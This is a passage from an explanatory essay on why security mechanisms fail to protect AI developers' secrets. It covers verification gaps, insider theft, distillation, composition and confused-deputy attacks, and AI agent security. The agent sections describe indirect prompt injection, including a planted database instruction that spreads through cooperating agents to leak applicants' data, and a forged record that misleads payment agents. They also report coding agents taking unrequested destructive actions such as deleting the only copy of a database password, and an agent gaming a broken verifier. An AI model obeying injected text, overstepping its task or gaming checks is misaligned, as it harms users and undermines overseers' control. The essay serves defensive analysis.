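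One of the eleven bugs was in code that Verdi's developers had generated from a verified program. If a machine returned after missing more than 500,000 requests, the function that listed them called itself so many times that it ran out of memory and crashed the server. The function was logically correct, but the proof treated memory as unlimited.

Two bugs were in specifications, one of them IronFleet's. Its server recognised duplicate requests and carried out each request only once, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the altered program still passed verification. The IronFleet developers didn't accept that the omission was a bug, because their definition of correctness had never included the feature. In this example of a requirement gap, two groups of experts read the same specification and disagreed about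 whether it was complete.

The remaining three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet came with a broken copy of the program that searches for proofs, and it crashed on startup. The tool that ran it stopped reading the output before the crash message and reported success. Together, these two bugs let any program pass verification, including one that asserted something false.

Sixteen bugs in three research prototypes are too few to give a reliable rate, and Fonseca and colleagues warn that they may have missed bugs elsewhere, such as in the operating system. Their comparison with ordinary software is still encouraging for verification. In one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in every system. They explain the difference by redundancy. A verified component violates a proved property only if the programmer makes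 a mistake and the specification or tools miss it, whereas a single mistake is enough to make an unverified component fail. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in its shim layer.

### Whether anyone can certify that the gaps are closed

Most of these bugs lay outside what the proofs covered. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap as long as the proof checker is correct. IronFleet's tools briefly approved everything, which reopened the gap.

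Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can, in general, certify that the other two gaps are closed. To certify that the requirement gap is closed, someone would have to show that the requirements permit exactly the behaviour that the responsible people would accept. One way would be to ask these people about every possible execution, but they can't answer, partly because much of what they want is tacit and partly because they form some opinions only when a case comes up. In the paper's example, a manager realises that large refunds need human approval, but only after an AI agent pays out its first four-figure refund. Listing every possible execution would also require a complete description of the world, which is the problem of the model gap.

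Another way would be to replace the people with a program that predicts their judgement. If it learned from past decisions, it could match all of them and still be wrong about a new case. If somebody wrote it by hand, it would have to contain all the tacit knowledge that the requirements left out.

Testing a system in the real world can't fully close the model gap, because some conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to test, and others don't exist yet. Proving the system correct against a more detailed description of the world doesn't close it either, because that description is also a model, and the proof can't establish that it leaves out nothing important. The world also changes after the proof is finished, sometimes because of the system. For example, attackers study a new defence and look for ways around it.

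This argument rests partly on plausible observations about how people discover what they want, so it isn't a theorem like the one Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved about access rights. It also requires a policy to permit exactly the right behaviour, which is more than security needs. A developer worried only about theft needs *Q* ⊆ *G* in the notation of the first section, meaning that the weights are safe in every state the policy allows, and it can get closer to this by forbidding more than necessary. But even a rule that no program may ever read the store allows a state in which a thief has carried off the disks. A rule that excludes this state has to mention buildings and people, and the designers can be wrong about both.

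The argument about the model gap is harder to avoid, and seL4 is good evidence for it. seL4's list of assumptions can be exhaustive because one entry says that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that entry covers every surprise about the hardware. For virtual memory, which separates programs from one another, seL4's maintainers had to find the conditions under which the kernel's own memory behaves normally. They ask readers to trust that they found them all, because here the proof "doesn't force us to be complete".

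Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception for narrow claims. Their example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps the last eight bits of the result, so that 200 + 100 gives 44. The circuit has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, the requirement fits in one line, and the rules of Boolean logic don't change. Someone can therefore certify that both gaps are closed for this property, but not for the circuit's timing or power consumption, which could leak the numbers.

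Engineers can use the exception by designing a system so that as much as possible depends on narrow claims. The claim "this device never passes more than a given number of bytes a day from one socket to the other" is much closer to the adder than "no outsider obtains the weights" is. Somebody still has to check that every cable out of the building goes through the device, but a person with a floor plan and a torch can do that and repeat it every week.

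Krentsel and colleagues also recommend writing a monitor for each important assumption that a computer can observe. If the proof assumes that only certain machines are on the network, a program can raise an alarm when another appears. The contractor's modem from the first section might have set off such an alarm if the monitor checked the devices attached to each machine and not only the official network. The alarm is useful because the assumption can fail well before anyone breaks the policy.

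### What verification is worth, and proofs written by AI

A proof is still worth having. seL4's proofs rule out whole classes of common programming errors in the kernel, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Attackers often use such errors to take over a machine. Developers with a verified kernel can stop worrying about these errors there and work on securing the drivers and the building. A failed proof is also useful, because it often reveals an assumption that nobody had noticed. However, proofs take labour, and the owner has to keep the system within their assumptions, which may mean doing without some devices and features.

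Proofs may come to require much less labour. Krentsel and colleagues (2026) cite recent work in which language models write a program together with a machine-checked proof that it is correct. Nobody has to trust the model, because the checker accepts or rejects a proof in the same way whoever wrote it. seL4's maintainers similarly say that checking their proofs is easy for a computer. But producing correct code for large and complex specifications is still an open research problem, according to Krentsel and colleagues.

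If proofs of this kind were easy to produce, they would narrow the evaluation gap and could also shrink the unverified shim layers where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs. But they would not show whether the specification is right. This is less of a problem in pure mathematics, where the model gap mostly disappears because nothing outside the formal system is relevant. Krentsel and colleagues link AI's impressive recent progress in mathematics to how reliably a computer can check the answers.

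Researchers are also working on translating informal statements into formal specifications. One method has an AI system translate the same statement several times independently, then tests whether the results are logically equivalent. If they differ, at least one is wrong or the original was ambiguous, and a person can investigate. This narrows the requirement gap a little. But if the original statement doesn't mention backup copies, every translation may leave them out too, and the test won't detect the omission.

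AI authors are also more likely to find flaws in the specification and the tools, because they can try a very large number of programs and keep whichever one the verifier accepts. An agent that wanted a fast result could have submitted any program to IronFleet's broken tools and had it accepted. Even with sound tools, an agent told to make the IronFleet server faster might have found the same seven lines that Fonseca and colleagues changed by hand. The faster server would have had a valid proof but carried out some requests twice.

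## Attacks made of permitted actions

A flawless mechanism blocks every forbidden action, but a thief may need only permitted ones. He can use the access his job gives him, buy answers like any other customer, or get a program that has more rights than he does to act for him. The mechanism works correctly in each case, so proving it correct would not prevent the loss. A stricter rule might, but it would usually stop some honest people from doing their work.

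### An engineer with access

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI models. His job required access to confidential documents about the chips, the machines and the programs that coordinate them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he started uploading this information to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He copied text from the documents into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded those.

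Google wanted to keep these designs inside the company, and its written policy clearly required this. Ding had signed an agreement to hold confidential information "in strict confidence", to use it only for Google's benefit, and not to take up competing business. He had also signed a code of conduct that required him to protect trade secrets. The indictment alleges that during this period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded another, and did not tell Google about either.

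The technical checks had less to go on.

| Google's check | What it observed | Why it did not stop Ding |
|---|---|---|
| Only staff whose duties relate to a subject may open its sensitive files | Ding's account and his duties | His job required the files |
| Two-factor login and identification of each device | His login and his company laptop | Both were genuine |
| A data loss prevention system monitors and logs certain transfers | PDF files made from notes | The conversion helped him avoid immediate detection |
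| Badge readers control the entrances | His badge, on three days in December 2023 | A colleague scanned it while he was in China |

Google detected a further upload in December 2023, which Ding had made from China to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. About three weeks later Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then searched its records of his network activity and found the earlier uploads, which nobody had noticed even though the first was 19 months old.

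The reported size of the theft varies with the source and with what is counted. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged that Ding stole more than 500 files, and the 2025 version alleged more than 1,000. After the trial, the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reported more than 2,000 stolen pages. In a motion quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), Ding's lawyers pointed out that the jury had found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets unproven.

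The jury nevertheless convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions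 on his company and four others.

Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports the defence's argument at trial that a broad range of Google's employees and contractors could open many of the documents. This mattered because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to protect it. The jury rejected the argument, so Google's precautions could be good enough to support a conviction even though they had failed to keep the documents inside the company.

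A limit on outbound data helps protect weights, but it would not have helped here. If a page takes up 100 kilobytes, 2,000 pages come to 200 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the 2 terabytes in the imaginary developer's weight store. Google could have closed the route Ding used by blocking all uploads from work laptops to personal accounts, with little inconvenience to honest staff. But he could still have photographed his screen. To prevent that too, Google would have had to confine the documents to supervised rooms without phones, and every engineer who needed to look up a detail of a chip would have had to go there.

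### Answers sold to competitors

A competitor can use distillation to copy a model's abilities from its answers, without stealing anything from the company's network.

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on an "industrial scale". Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that they generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

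Anthropic wanted to keep competitors from acquiring Claude's abilities in this way. Its written rules included terms of service and a ban on use in China, but its systems enforced a rule closer to "an account that has passed our checks may ask questions". By Anthropic's figures, the average account had about 670 exchanges, which a programmer who uses the model every day might also reach within weeks. Each answer went to an account that appeared to be entitled to it.

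The accounts broke the rules, so better identity checks would have stopped some of them. But the answers would have been just as useful to the three companies if a genuine customer in a permitted country had bought them and passed them on. Neither route involves taking the weights, so a developer whose only security goal was to keep the weights from outsiders would have fully met it while a competitor trained a similar model.

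The figures are Anthropic's own, and none of the accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. People also disagree about what to call the practice. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the companies had extracted Claude's capabilities "illegally", whereas Anthropic's word was "illicitly". Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate way to train models, and that leading developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. "Theft" fits this case less well than Ding's, because Anthropic sells Claude's answers and a jury has convicted Ding. Anthropic's complaint about the false accounts is stronger.

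Stricter rules would mostly burden other customers. If Anthropic allowed each account only 300 exchanges in the same period, the companies would need about 53,000 accounts instead of 24,000, while an honest programmer who reached the limit would have to stop work. A developer can also shorten the answers or hide the model's reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training but also harder for customers to check.

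### Operations that are harmful together

A rule may also classify each step correctly but not account for the steps' combined effect. Thiergart and colleagues warn about composition attacks, which exploit this.

A small example shows how such an attack could work. Much of a model's calculation consists of multiplying a table of weights by a list of numbers that represents the input. Suppose the table has the rows (2, 5) and (7, 1), and the developer wants to keep it secret. The enforced rule allows approved programs only to multiply the table by an input and export the result.

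1. The attacker multiplies the table by the input (1, 0). The result is (2 × 1 + 5 × 0, 7 × 1 + 1 × 0), or (2, 7), which is the table's first column. He exports it.
2. He multiplies the table by (0, 1). The result is (5, 1), the second column, and he exports that too.

He now has the whole table, although he never asked to read it. A table with 10,000 columns would take 10,000 multiplications, about as many as the chip does with that table to produce 10,000 tokens for customers. The developer can't forbid multiplication, and it can't forbid all exports either, because customers have to receive their answers.

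Thiergart and colleagues see promise in two remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the chip controls access to its own memory and its firmware (the built-in software) attests to the sequence of tasks. A verifier could then refuse a sequence that nobody had approved. The other is to fuse many small operations into larger ones and verify that none of the larger ones can export protected data, alone or in combination. In the example, a fused operation would complete the calculation of the next word of the answer and export only that word, so the attacker would never see a column of the table.

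The second remedy doesn't require cooperation from the chip maker, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that it may make the developer's software more complex. It would also hinder researchers who study how a model works internally, because the fused operation hides the intermediate numbers they need. They would need separate access to those numbers, with its own rules.

The draft's physical limit on data leaving a weight enclave is a backstop against such attacks, but it also restricts legitimate transfers. Developers who train one model at several sites might have to train separately during the day and then exchange updates on disks, though Thiergart and colleagues offer this only as a speculative example.

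### Borrowed authority

Norm Hardy described a different kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), based on an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers used a compiler that collected statistics on its own use. The company had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save these statistics. That directory also contained the company's billing records.

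The compiler could also write debugging information to any file the customer named. One customer gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file, and it did, so the debugging information replaced the billing records.

Tymshare wanted to keep customers from altering its bills, and a customer who tried to open the billing file directly would have failed. But the operating system enforced the rule that a program may write wherever the program has permission. The compiler was a "deputy" acting for both the company and the customer, and the operating system had no way to distinguish which of them it was opening the file for.

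The same thing could happen at the weight store. Suppose an approved program tests the model and writes reports, and staff can attach a file of their choice to each report. An employee who has no access to the weights asks for a report and names the weights file as the attachment. The program requests the file, and the store grants the request because the program is approved.

Hardy's remedy was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a token for the debugging file, and he had none for the billing file. The compiler would have used its own token only for its statistics. Programmers have to rewrite software to use capabilities, which can take a lot of effort in an old system, but honest users lose almost nothing. Under the stricter rule, access depends on whom the program is acting for, which was not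 a factor under the old one.

### A signed update

Most organisations also give authority to their suppliers. A common rule is to install an update only if it has the supplier's digital signature, which shows that nobody has changed the file since the supplier signed it. The rule is meant to keep attackers' code off the organisation's machines.

In 2020, customers of the American software company SolarWinds followed this rule and installed a backdoor. Intruders, whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had broken into the system that turned SolarWinds' source code into finished software. They inserted the backdoor into Orion, a program for monitoring networks, before SolarWinds signed the program, so the signature was genuine. Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected version, and the US government later found that the intruders had gone further at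 nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

An AI developer with the strictest signing rule would have been exposed in the same way if it trusted such a supplier, because a signature, though good evidence of who released a program, is poor evidence of what the program does.

Some stricter rules are worth adopting despite their drawbacks. A supplier can have separate machines build the program from the same source code and compare the results, which exposes a change that an intruder makes on only one of them, but not a change in the source code itself. A customer can block the monitoring program from connecting to the internet so that a backdoor can't fetch instructions from outside, though this also disables any feature that needs a connection. Inspecting every update in depth costs more and is slow. Meanwhile, the customer keeps running the old version, which may have flaws that attackers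 already know about.

### Know-how

In the first section, the courier's backup disks passed every check because no rule covered copies. The developer can fix this by requiring that all copies be encrypted and the keys kept in separate hardware. Restoring a backup becomes slower, and losing a key makes the copy worthless, but ordinary work continues. A similar rule for what the staff know is much harder to write.

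*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier framework for weights to the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. This knowledge is valuable. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of improvements amount to three halvings. If a developer had kept all of them secret, a competitor who learned them could match its results with an eighth of the computing power otherwise needed.

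Weights are one large file that the developer can keep on guarded servers. Know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a useful idea may fit in a sentence. Someone can reveal it in conversation, or a visitor can read it on a screen. Stealing the weights can also reveal some of the know-how used to make them, so protecting the know-how requires protecting the weights too.

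Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways for an attacker to obtain such knowledge. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence and other threats that involve no hacking as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs. An employee can accidentally give away secrets at a conference or a party. This may well break a written policy, but no mechanism is there to enforce it.

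The main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information, staff and systems so that few people know the whole. The first two levels of protection require little more than good practice. The third adds formal classification of data and a programme against insider threats. At the two highest levels, a developer may have to put researchers in isolated, shielded rooms, vet them to government standards, and restrict their travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting know-how to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because these restrictions affect everyday work. For example, a researcher who can't hear about a colleague's failed experiment may spend a month repeating it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide whether the protection is worth the lost productivity, and they note that one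 might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how only at level 2.

### What the mechanism can observe

These cases all arise because a mechanism can use only what it observes, and an honest action and a harmful one may produce the same observations. Someone may read a document to plan next week's work or to start a rival company, and may buy an answer to fix a program or to train a competing model. When the observations are identical, any rule that uses only those observations must allow both actions or block both. Schneider's argument about the program that prints at random and the program that copies the weights has the same form.

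Someone preparing to steal usually behaves a little differently from his colleagues. He may open more files or work at odd hours, so a developer can build a detector that looks for such signs. But thieves are so rare that even a very good detector is unreliable.

Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, one of whom is a thief. Its detector catches 99 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest people.

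| | People | Share flagged | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 1 | 99% | 0.99 |
| Honest staff | 1,999 | 1% | 19.99 |

The company should expect about 20 false alarms for each true one. The chance that a flagged person is the thief is 0.99 / (0.99 + 19.99), or just under 5 per cent. A detector that never missed a thief would hardly change this, because nearly all the alarms come from honest staff. To get two false alarms for each true one, the company would have to cut the error rate for honest staff to 0.1 per cent.

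Whether the company can tolerate this many false alarms depends on how it responds to them. It can interview 21 people, but it can't lock 20 innocent engineers out of their work every time it runs the detector. Monthly runs could produce 240 false alarms a year. Blocking people automatically therefore requires much stronger evidence than flagging them for a person to review.

The same arithmetic applies to investigators. If most of the people they question have an innocent explanation, they will be inclined to accept a plausible one. This may partly explain why Google at first accepted Ding's explanation, although nothing in the indictment establishes it. The news from the conference in Beijing made theft more likely. If an investigator already thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone is a thief, an alarm from the detector in the example raises the probability to 99 per cent. The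 detector is no more accurate than before, but the investigator now has other evidence about the person.

A second detector could also supply such evidence. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, both detectors will flag, on average, about 0.98 thieves and 0.2 honest people, so a person flagged by both has an 83 per cent chance of being the thief. Independence is a strong assumption, however, because the same innocent reason may trigger both detectors. For example, an engineer who has just joined a project will open unfamiliar files and also work late.

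When a company tries to detect distillation, false alarms harm its customers. Suppose 24,000 of 10 million accounts are fraudulent. A detector with the same error rates would find 23,760 of them and also flag almost 100,000 honest customers. If the company suspended every flagged account, it would suspend about four honest customers for each fraudulent account it stopped.

### Whether these are merely bad policies

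Blaming these losses on bad policies rather than on enforcement is useful only where somebody can write a better rule in terms of things the mechanism observes, and where people can still do their jobs under it. In one sense a good policy would always have prevented the losses, but a machine cannot apply a rule like "allow only what is harmless".

By that test, the objection is right about several cases. Tymshare could have distinguished the customer's authority from the compiler's. A developer can ban unencrypted copies of its weights and uploads to personal accounts. These policies were bad and fairly easy to fix, and an organisation that suffers such a loss today has little excuse.

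Comparing builds, isolating the monitoring program and fusing operations on the chip would all make supplier and composition attacks harder, but each takes time or reduces flexibility. Some attacks would still be possible. For example, a patient intruder could change the supplier's source code. The owner has to decide how much work to give up for more protection.

No change to the rules could fully prevent distillation or the loss of know-how without also stopping legitimate work. In distillation, a competitor trains its model on the same answers that the developer sells to customers. Know-how is hard to contain because researchers need to understand the methods they are improving, and they keep that understanding when they leave. An engineer who joins a competitor can return her laptop, delete every file and pass every check at the door, and she will still know how to train the model. The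 developer can make copying slower and more expensive, divide secrets among more people, and watch for signs of misuse.

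## Writing correct rules for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools. It runs commands, edits files, queries databases and sends messages, often with somebody's credentials. AI developers run agents inside their own networks, so the rules agents must follow are part of the developers' security. A company can threaten to sue an engineer who breaks a confidentiality agreement, but it can't deter an agent this way, so it depends even more on rules that a machine can enforce.

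Outsiders can also influence an agent without breaking into anything. A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, and it may treat a sentence in a web page or an email as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Training makes models better at ignoring such sentences, but persistent attackers have kept finding ones that work.

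### From proposed action to decision

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The model may propose any action, and a reference monitor outside the model allows or blocks it.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one such checker, the Open Agent Passport, which Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, develops. Each agent has a "passport", a signed list of what it may do and within what limits. Suppose the developer with the weight store has an agent that runs evaluations, and its passport lets it read test results and message five colleagues. The agent proposes to send a results file to an address outside the company.

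1. The software that runs the agent holds the request, which consists of a tool's name and some arguments, and passes it to the checker.
2. The checker confirms that the passport is active and covers sending messages. Otherwise it refuses.
3. It looks up the rules for sending messages. If nobody has written any, it refuses.
4. It compares the request with each rule. One rule excludes recipients who are not on the list, so the checker refuses this request.
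5. If no rule had excluded the request, the checker would have allowed it or, for actions that need approval, referred it to a person. (Uchibeke had specified the referral but not yet built it.)

The checker signs a record of every decision. The same request, passport and rules always produce the same decision, because no language model is involved. Rules may only compare numbers and look things up in lists, so the check always finishes. In the company's own measurements, the median check took 53 milliseconds.

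A checker that can only refuse requests can enforce only what Schneider called safety properties, which are rules that something bad must never happen. This checker also checks each request separately, so it would allow a series of small transfers that together exceed a limit. A draft of the next version keeps running totals to prevent this.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions: the software that runs the agent calls the checker before every action, the checker works as specified, and nobody steals the signing keys. The checker can't establish the first, because the call happens outside it. Someone who controls that software can leave the call out.

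### A contest and a replay

APort ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. At the easiest level, 74.6 per cent of 788 attempts succeeded. At the hardest level, which carried a $5,000 prize, none of the 879 attempts succeeded.

Apart from a few early attempts, the checker ran at both levels, so the two figures do not compare an agent with and without a checker. At the easiest level, the policy allowed payments to anybody up to a high limit, and the checker approved 581 of the 586 requests that reached it. At the hardest, the agent's passport gave it no right to make payments. The checker enforced the policy in both cases, and the difference in the attackers' success came almost entirely from the policy. Contestants also chose their own level, so this was not a controlled experiment. The policy at the hardest level also left the banking agent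 of little use, because it was never allowed to pay anyone.

A better test followed in September. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models in a simulated bank, with and without the checker. At three of the levels, the policy allowed payments only to one or a few approved recipients.

| At those three levels | Without the checker | With the checker |
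|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |
| Runs with any successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |

Without the checker, the models rarely paid a forbidden recipient, and five never did. The checker blocked the remaining forbidden payments while still allowing others. One group of attacks included a forged record that the recipient had already passed verification. This record misled seven models but did not affect the checker, which looks only at the actual recipient.

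A checker that never fails in a test may still fail occasionally in use. The attacks behind the 69,297 runs came from 790 sessions, and attacks from the same session tend to resemble each other, so sessions are the safer unit to count. If one session in 263 (about 0.38 per cent) contained an attack that could beat the checker, the chance of seeing none in 790 would be (1 − 1/263)⁷⁹⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the test alone can't rule out a rate up to that level. The rule's simplicity is a better reason for confidence, because a person can see why persuasion can't change its result.

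People trying to cheat the bank prompted all the payments in the last row of the table, because every message in the test came from an attack. The money went to approved recipients and the payments broke no rule, but Uchibeke did not try to judge whether the people asking were entitled to them. A list of approved recipients restricts where money may go, but it can't establish whether the bank owes it. The test also included no honest customers, so it can't show how often the checker would block legitimate requests.

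### Separating instructions from data

A list of allowed recipients doesn't help when the right recipient depends on the task. An agent may have good reason to email almost anyone. The developer wants it to email the people its user has in mind, but not a stranger whose address appears in a document. CaMeL, a design published in 2025, addresses this problem by using two models.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a summary of the notes from Monday's meeting. A planning model reads the request, but never the notes, and writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to Bob. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email a stranger, it may corrupt the summary, but it can't add another email to the program.

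In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the guarantee is that the choice and order of the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a new one.

An attacker can still do damage without changing the plan. If the program looks up Bob's address in the notes, someone who can edit the notes can put in a different address. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every action. For example, the policy might allow private data to go only to people who have permission to read it. These checks block only what the policy forbids, so a mistake in the policy can let an attack through.

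*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when CaMeL was rerun with its policy checks switched off, 138 of 141 attacks of one kind succeeded against one of the models. With the checks on, all attacks failed, but the agent completed far fewer of its legitimate tasks, a "utility collapse". In the same tests, another system, RANDORI, had near-perfect security with no such loss, so the loss may come from CaMeL's design more than from policy checks in general.

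In one task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The agent wrote a program that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, including the attacker's. A mechanism that separates instructions from data can't protect a user who asks for data to be treated as instructions, and CaMeL's threat model had already excluded this kind of case.

Keeping to a fixed plan makes agents less useful even without a security policy. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave 112 professional tasks to teams of agents, with and without CaMeL on each agent. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. One difficulty is that the planning model must write code to handle results it has never seen, so the researchers first had to describe every tool's output. The smaller loss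 for the stronger models suggests that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning, though it is still large for a business that depends on the work.

### Agents that instruct other agents

The main finding of Peters-Gill and colleagues is that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. In their example, a coordinating agent gets information about job applicants from a database agent and asks a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. Somebody has planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' details to an outsider. The first two agents treat this instruction as untrusted data and follow their original plans. But the coordinator's message to the messaging agent includes the summary, which contains the instruction, and the messaging agent treats any message from its caller as a trusted request. It therefore includes the instruction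 in its plan and also sends the applicants' details to the outsider.

All three agents obeyed their own rules. The messaging agent's rule relied on its caller's message coming from somebody trustworthy, but nobody had ensured that it did, much as nobody had proved that the Wi-Fi handshake would keep packet numbers from repeating. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this problem affects every hierarchy of two or more agents in which some tool returns untrusted data and the agents can use one tool's result in their next request.

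The proposed remedy gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On the paper's own benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the two channels. Adding the channels lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. However, the attacks were not tailored to the new defence, and all of them failed against one of the five models even without protection.

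### The author of the policy

All these mechanisms enforce a policy that somebody wrote. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, July 2026) surveyed 39 papers on controlling what agents do to the computers they run on. It found that every enforcement mechanism it reviewed assumed an honest author who had specified the policy correctly. None of the papers studied what happens when a policy contradicts itself, or when its author grants broad access because working out narrower access would take longer.

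Rashidi's search was not exhaustive, so he may have missed a study of this kind. Researchers also know that enforcing a policy does not establish that it captures what people intended, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges. But the survey shows where researchers have put their effort, and it gives one indication of how well ordinary developers write rules. Of 1,709 command denylists (lists of commands that an agent may not run) collected from GitHub, between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass the researchers tried.

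Many of these lists are better described as failures of policy, specifically requirement gaps, although Rashidi counts them as failures of enforcement. A checker can enforce a list perfectly, refusing every command on it, and still allow the effect the list's author wanted to prevent, such as deleting a directory, because a computer usually offers many commands with the same effect.

A list of permitted commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because any command its author forgot stays blocked. But the author can still permit an unsafe command by mistake. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such a mistake in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it exempted one network command that an attacker could use to steal secrets from a developer's machine.

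### Actions that nobody requested

Agents can also do damage when no attacker is involved. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four programming agents on ordinary tasks and counted how often they did something outside the task. The paper calls an action overeager if the user had not authorised it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changed something or read sensitive data.

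In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth looks outdated from its name but contains the only copy of the passwords for a live database. Three of the four agents deleted it. The task required deleting files, so the agents had permission to do so, and a rule about who may delete files would not have stopped them.

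Rashidi's survey summarises the results as benign but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1 per cent. In the original study, however, "benign" describes the user's request, and the agent's actions could be harmful, such as destroying the only copy of a password. Rates were also higher for some combinations of agent and model, reaching 27.7 per cent across the whole study of 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. The 17.1 per cent figure comes from a comparison in which Claude Code received the same tasks with and without a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. It never overstepped with the paragraph, but did so in 17.1 per cent of cases without it (about 13 in 76, calculated from the published significance level).

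*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that searches for tasks likely to make agents overstep, found that they did so in 19.51 per cent of tasks. Because of this search, the figure is weak evidence of how often agents overstep in everyday use.

The design of the software around the model greatly affected the rates. OpenHands, which asks the user before it continues, had rates of 0.2 to 4.5 per cent, while the three more permissive products had rates of 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. Asking works partly because the user knows things nobody has written down, such as which password file is still in use. But asking takes the user's time, and people who have to approve every step tend to stop reading what they approve.

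The clear statement of consent also worked remarkably well, at least for Claude Code. Qu and colleagues interpret this as a flaw in the obvious way of testing agents, since an agent told the boundaries no longer has to infer them. For developers the result is useful, because a paragraph takes little effort to write. But nothing outside the model enforces this written policy, so the agent can still ignore it. Qu and colleagues ran the agents with their permission checks disabled, and Rashidi points out that nobody has yet measured how many of the unwanted actions an independent checker would have caught.

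### Translating intentions into rules

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes letting people state what they want in plain language and having a program turn this into rules for the checker. Ordinary software does a fixed job, so its developer can work out the necessary permissions once. An agent gets a new task with every request, and the permissions it needs may change halfway through, so a person can't keep up with writing the rules by hand.

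The proposal also includes a criterion for a correct translation, called mutual entailment. Let *N* be the instruction in natural language and *P* the formal policy. For every state the system can reach and every action the agent could propose there, *P* must allow the action if and only if *N* does.

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to clean up the old evaluation files and not to send anything sensitive outside the team. A program translates these instructions into two rules. The agent may delete files in the evaluation folder that are more than 30 days old, and it may send files not labeled "confidential" to addresses on the team list.

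| Situation | The engineer's intention | The formal policy |
|---|---|---|
| A 31-day-old file holds the only copy of an encryption key | Keep it | Allows deletion |
| The agent has copied a password into an unlabelled file | Don't send it | Allows sending to the team list, which still includes a contractor who has left |
| A new colleague who is not yet on the list needs a harmless file | Send it | Refuses |

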